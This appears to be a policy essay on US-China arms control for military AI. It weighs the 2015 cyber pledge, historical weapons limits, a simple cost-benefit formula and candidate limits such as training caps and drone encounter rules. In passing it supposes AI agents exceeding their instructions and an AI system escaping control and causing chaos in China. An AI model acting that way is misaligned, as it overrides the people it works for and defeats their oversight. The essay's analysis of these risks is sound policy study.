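The agreement didn't last long. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking three firms. One of the employees had allegedly stolen files from Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment, in January 2016, less than four months after the agreement. The theft would have broken the agreement only if the Chinese government was involved, which the prosecutors did not allege. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men who, it said, had worked with the Ministry of State Security to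 steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations.

By then the two countries were fighting a trade war. Washington had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly as punishment for technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping its word. American officials also had more reason to publicize breaches. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Beijing broke its word more often, American officials publicized breaches more often, or both.

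The 2015 pledge was more precise than the statements from Shenzhen. It named the conduct, the purpose and the party responsible, so officials could say in 2018 exactly what they thought China had broken, and a signature would have added little to that. The pledge seems to have influenced China's behaviour for a year or two. That is a better result than sceptics of unsigned promises would predict, though the threat of sanctions, which was still recent, probably influenced China more than the promise did.

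The wording that made the pledge acceptable would seriously weaken it if it were applied to AI agents. A government breaks the pledge only if it steals or "knowingly" supports theft. Nobody in Washington knowingly supported the attack on Hugging Face, so a similar break-in at a Chinese company would not breach the pledge. A government could also order a theft and then claim that an agent had exceeded its instructions. Ruling out that excuse would require holding each government responsible for what its companies' agents do, whether or not anyone gave an order, and neither country has proposed that.

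## When a shared limit becomes worth its price

Holding each government responsible for its companies' AI agents would close a loophole, but it would also expose that government to blame for accidents. Other limits on military AI have drawbacks too, because a government that accepts a limit gives up an option it could have used and may find out too late that its rival kept it.

### Why some limits lasted

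In the CNAS report that suggested banning small armed drones, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied when states had been willing to accept the disadvantages of limiting their weapons. They list 44 attempts to do so, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and explain the results by how desirable and how feasible each limit was.

A limit is desirable if states want to keep a weapon from their rivals more than they want it for themselves. That depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its cruelty, the harm it does to civilians and the instability it causes. Whether a limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it, whether each side can tell if the other is obeying it, and how many states have to join.

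A weapon's military value matters most in whether countries give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but the countries that rely on them have kept them, while most countries have given up gas. Gas has some use in battle because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see and shoot. But it was rarely decisive, and the enemy could use it too. Armies gave up even less under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they may still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily.

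Some rules failed because militaries couldn't obey them. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried this early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities, as Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. A rule that AI agents must stay out of a rival's power grid would have the same weakness, because an agent could break it by accident.

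Rules for new weapons can also fail by defining the technology too narrowly. In 1899 governments banned gas fired in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking the ban. The laser ban avoids this problem by covering any laser designed to blind, whatever its power. A cap on AI training measured in FLOP is closer to the 1899 rule, because it limits a technical quantity rather than a purpose.

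Whether a limit is formally agreed seems to make little difference to its success, though the evidence is limited. Of the 44 cases, three involved no explicit agreement and three involved agreements that weren't legally binding, and Scharre and Lamberth count all six as at least partly successful. But unspoken restraint that failed leaves few records, so their list probably misses many failures. The three non-binding agreements also restrict only exports, which requires little sacrifice from their members.

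Fear of retaliation seems to matter much more. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

This framework explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because historians know how useful gas was, but nobody yet knows how useful most military AI will be. Some of the ratings are also generous. Scharre and Lamberth count the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, despite the huge secret programme the Soviet Union ran while it was a member.

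### Putting numbers on the price

A simple test combines desirability with the risk of cheating. A limit is worth its price to a government if

D > V + pL

D is the danger that the limit removes, and V is the military value the government gives up. L is what the government loses if the rival cheats, and p is the chance that the rival cheats without being caught in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 10, V is 4 and L is 15. L includes 10 points for the danger coming back and 5 for the advantage the cheat gains. The limit is worthwhile only if 10 is more than 4 + 15p, so p has to be below 0.4.

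The monitoring this requires depends on how much a government trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival is 50 percent likely to cheat, it needs to catch slightly more than one cheat in five. If it is certain the rival will cheat, as Dodge and Hochberg are about China, it needs to catch slightly more than three in five. Distrust alone therefore doesn't rule out a limit, but it makes good monitoring essential.

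| Situation | D | V | L | The limit pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 4 | 15 | 0.40 |
| The weapon is twice as useful | 10 | 8 | 15 | 0.13 |
| The danger turns out to be twice as great | 20 | 4 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Nothing useful to give up, and no advantage in cheating | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |

The last row resembles the Lima pledge on nuclear launches, which made sense for both governments without inspectors. But if V is greater than D, no amount of inspection can make the limit worthwhile. The limit has to pass the test for each government, using that government's own numbers. The test also leaves out one drawback of inspections, which is that inspectors might learn secrets.

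### Who expects to win

Daley thinks a government would have no reason to accept even monitoring of large training runs if it expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly. The side that expected to lose might welcome such monitoring.

Suppose the winner of a lasting lead in AI gains 10 points and the loser loses 10, and that a cap on development would prevent either government from winning. A government that puts its chance of winning at 50 percent gives up nothing, on average, by accepting the cap. At 70 percent, it gives up an expected 4 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), and at 90 percent it gives up 8. Both governments can believe they have a 70 percent chance, although at least one must be wrong.

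Leaders in Washington clearly hope for a lasting lead. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Frudd, and Bessent said "we must stay ahead". Bessent leads the AI dialogue with China, but his department also helped write the November rule that tightened chip controls, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Beijing probably isn't ready to accept second place either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

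A lead may be worth less than these leaders think. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects conflicting views on how dangerous the race is. In it, James Fearon argues that even a country with a massive lead in AI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. The invader would have to destroy or block those weapons with a plan it could not have tested in real conditions, while the rival could use decoys and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If leaders accepted this, they would have less to lose from a cap. But Karl Mueller, also in the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so fear of such a breakthrough alone could lead a government to attack first.

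Rough parity should also make a limit easier to accept, because neither side then has to lock in a disadvantage. The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and signed limits in 1972, after it had caught up. Parity between the United States and China is only partial. McGuire puts the American lead in AI models at eight months, but Bessent told CNBC that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times. China also has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States.

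McGuire draws the opposite conclusion and wants the United States to widen its lead. If China fell far behind and felt threatened by American AI, he argues, it would accept limits in return for "even modest constraints" on the United States. Japan's example gives this some support. It accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it couldn't afford to match American shipbuilding, but twelve years later it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. A wider lead would also give Washington more to lose by accepting constraints, so McGuire's plan might make China willing to negotiate but leave the United States with little reason to do so.

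### Shared danger and the Cuban crisis

Both governments face some of the same dangers, such as a terrorist group using AI to build a biological weapon. In May, Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings.

China's leaders have a further reason to worry, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank. An AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company that rushed a release.

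This condition holds at the end of 2026, but it mostly favours limits on who can obtain a dangerous model, which would still let both armed forces use it. The same danger can also be a reason to race. Bessent, for example, told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead.

A frightening incident can make leaders take a danger more seriously. McGuire's example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis, but that by the following August the two governments had signed agreements on a hotline and a limited test ban. He adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar.

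The crisis probably sped up both agreements, but McGuire gives it too much credit. The test-ban talks were already four years old, and the crisis didn't settle the dispute over inspections. Fear made the two governments more willing to sign a ban, but only on tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

The shocks of 2026 have been smaller. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed both governments and prompted discussions about reviving an emergency channel. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. The two governments have since promised a channel similar to the 1963 hotline, but no limit comparable to the test ban.

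Kitsch Liao told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The destruction of the school in Minab evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because it didn't threaten either country's leaders. A worse incident could also lead governments to abandon restraint, as Britain and Germany did after the stray bombs of 1940. If an AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might respond as Britain did. McGuire himself calls waiting for a disaster a gamble.

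Easier verification would make cheating riskier without a disaster having to happen first, but it isn't available yet. The most promising ways to monitor AI chips are still designs or prototypes, and they would reveal almost nothing about the software in a drone.

### Firmer limits, or none at all

The most ambitious formal proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and banned research towards superintelligence. According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but would become less effective as AI advances.

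The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to slow the development of the most advanced models, though it stops short of calling for a treaty. It argues that this would give researchers trying to keep AI under control more time, which they lack more than chips or money. By early September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which didn't explain how the pacing would work.

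The think tank asked the September dialogue for five results:

- an emergency channel
- a definition of the AI threats serious enough to justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi

The governments promised the channel and agreed to meet again, but they haven't published a definition or a joint statement. The research proposal requires the least trust. The think tank believes the United States might want to publish some safety methods even if China published nothing, because those methods could make Chinese models safer too. However, some of them could also make weapons more reliable, so publishing them would carry some risk.

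On 8 September, Bessent rejected the idea of slowing down. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is an objection to the United States pausing on its own, and a Chinese promise to pause that Washington could check would answer it.

Beijing has hinted at conditions for talks. In a post that many observers read as a signal from the government, the state broadcaster CCTV said that the two sides should separate real security threats from technological competition. It also said that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. Washington has partly done this by using export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. But it acted for its own reasons and could reverse the policy without asking China.

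Others think that any limit would help the rival. NIPP, the institute where Dodge works, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the race and says it removed the previous administration's rules to gain speed. Under a cap, for example, both countries must stop at the same level. If the United States is eight months ahead, it reaches that level first and waits, and China catches up in model size eight months later.

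This is a strong argument against a cap from Washington's point of view. Formal talks with China on governing AI also had "almost no support" among American policymakers in May, according to Aalok Mehta of CSIS, an American think tank. But the argument against a cap doesn't apply to limits that leave America's lead in AI intact, such as keeping an American patrol vessel a mile away from a Chinese destroyer.

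McGuire comes close to denying this when he calls nuclear launch decisions "a class of one", because he thinks they are the only military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He may well be right, but a rule on how an uncrewed vessel behaves lets both navies use as much AI as they like.

### Does informal practice lead to a treaty?

Scharre and Lamberth think one agreement often makes the next easier, as the ban on landmines probably did for cluster munitions. It is less clear whether restraint without a signed agreement has the same effect, and the history includes one case where it did and one where it did not.

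Nuclear testing is the encouraging precedent. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began in 1976 and included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, tested its monitoring methods by exchanging seismic data, even though governments weren't negotiating a full test ban for much of that time. Those methods later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley warns that the group could work within existing arms-control institutions. An AI version would have to start without such institutions.

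Anti-satellite weapons are the discouraging case. CNAS lists them as an example of tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. The restraint was loose, since both countries tested such weapons, but it may have made a treaty seem less urgent. Formal talks failed, partly over inspections. China was not part of the arrangement, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. No treaty forbade the test, which left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

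Two cases can't establish a rule, but the scientists developed methods that a treaty could use, while the two superpowers left only a habit that a third country didn't share. If American and Chinese specialists jointly tested ways to record who approved a drone strike, their work would be closer to the scientists', whereas more statements about human control would be closer to the superpowers' habit.

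### Four limits compared

The scores below are rough judgements from 1 (low) to 5 (high). An attractive limit scores low in the first column and high in the other two.

| Limit | Value given up | Visibility of a breach | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people decide to launch nuclear weapons | 1: neither leader wants to hand over the decision | 1: it happens inside a headquarters | 5: nuclear war by mistake |
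| Rules for encounters between uncrewed ships or aircraft | 2: less close surveillance | 4: radar shows the movements, but not the cause | 3: a clash that could spread |
| No cyberattack on nuclear command unless a person orders it | 2: slower operations | 1: the victim can't see who gave the order | 5: a false alarm or lost control of weapons |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 5: the leader may lose its lead | 3: large sites are visible, small or split runs are not | 4: serious, but disputed |

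Rules for encounters are the best candidate for the first formal agreement, although they address the smallest of the four dangers and would do little once a war had started. Both navies could check compliance using equipment they already have, and a treaty would add agreed distances and a regular forum for complaints.

The launch pledge is already worth keeping without verification, so turning it into a treaty would change little unless the text also covered warning and advice. The cyberattack rule is also worth keeping without verification in peacetime, when neither government wants a program to start a nuclear crisis. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command would make a breach easier to recognize, because the victim would no longer need to know who gave the order. But it would restrict both armed forces more, and the victim would still have to trace the attack.

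A cap on training fails the test in Washington for now. The United States would have to give up a lead that its president expects to be decisive, in return for protection against a danger that worries his administration less than it worries the letter's signatories. Better monitoring would not change that unless the administration also came to fear the models more or expect less from winning.
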